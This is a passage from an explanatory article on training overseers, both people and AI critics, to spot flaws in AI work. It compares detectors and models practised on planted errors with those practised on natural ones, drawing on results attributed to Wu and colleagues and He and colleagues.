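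Even so, the skill transferred poorly. One model recognised 83% of planted multiplication errors but only 20% of natural ones. Another recognised 100% and 78%, but it corrected 99% of the planted errors and only 40% of the natural ones. It often flagged a mistake and then repeated it. On Sudoku, where the researchers did not report a similar check of how closely planted errors matched natural ones, its recognition rate fell from 94% on planted errors to 8% on natural ones.

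Wu and colleagues' explanation is that natural errors depend on their context. The generator put wrong sums at random places, whereas a model produces them where the context makes them likely. Seeing the same wrong number elsewhere doesn't remove whatever made it likely in that context.

This is a harder test than most overseers face, because the models were checking solutions of the kind they would write themselves. A person checking an AI model's work doesn't share all of its weaknesses, so the result is more worrying for AI critics from the same family as the model they check. For both people and AI critics, it is a reason to keep the overseen system's own mistakes in their original documents when using them for practice. The researchers also did not count how often the models reported a mistake where there was none, so the recognition rates may partly reflect a general tendency to report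 mistakes.

### Prevalence, and finishing on natural flaws

Natural flaws are scarce, so the practical question is how to use a few of them alongside many planted ones. To test this, He and colleagues used about 147,000 functions containing a planted wrong variable and only 626 containing a natural one. They trained their bug detector in several ways, then ran each version on 61,875 functions from other projects, of which 336 had a known natural bug. The counts and d′ values below are derived from their published percentages.

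| Training | Functions flagged | Known bugs among them | Precision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs, in half of the functions | About 3,470 | 119 | 3% | 1.2 |
| The same, with the natural bugs and their sound functions mixed in | About 1,430 | 81 | 6% | 1.3 |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs made rare | 59 | 21 | 36% | 1.7 |
| Planted bugs, then natural bugs, also rare | 71 | 46 | 65% | 2.3 |

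The most informative comparison is between the last two rows. Both detectors practised first on many planted bugs and then on a set with about 190 sound functions for each flawed one. They differed only in whether the bugs in the second set were planted or natural. The detector given natural bugs caught more than twice as many bugs as the other and raised fewer false alarms. Making planted bugs rare corrected most of the overflagging, but only natural bugs helped the detector find more once it had become cautious.

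Training on planted and natural bugs mixed together hardly helped, because the planted ones outnumbered the natural ones by more than 200 to 1. Training on natural bugs alone was even worse, as that detector never flagged anything. Training on planted bugs seems to have provided the basics, which training on natural bugs then corrected. At false-alarm rates this low, d′ is sensitive to the assumption of bell curves, but He and colleagues' measure, which averages precision over many settings, also puts the last method well ahead of the first two.

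The best detector still missed 86% of the bugs. It did much better on wrong-operator bugs, such as "less than" instead of "at most". It found 216 of 491 of these with 413 warnings, while a detector trained only on planted bugs found 241 with about 2,490 warnings. The researchers also ran the wrong-variable detector on the latest versions of more than a thousand projects and inspected 100 of its warnings by hand. Fifty were real bugs, ten pointed to poor code and 40 were false alarms.

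When He and colleagues varied how many natural bugs they trained a detector on, a small number made it more cautious and lowered its hit rate. The hit rate began to recover only once the detector was trained on between 16% and 32% of the natural set, very roughly 100 to 200 bugs.

A course for people could use the same order, starting with planted flaws and finishing with natural flaws from the system the trainees will oversee. It is less certain that flaws should also be rare at the end. Developers can adjust a detector's threshold after training to make it less cautious, but a person who has spent a week seeing almost nothing wrong may start to miss the flaws that do appear, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. It may be safer to include plenty of sound work but keep flaws more common than they naturally are, tell trainees how common flaws will be in the job, and check their false-alarm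 rate once they start work.
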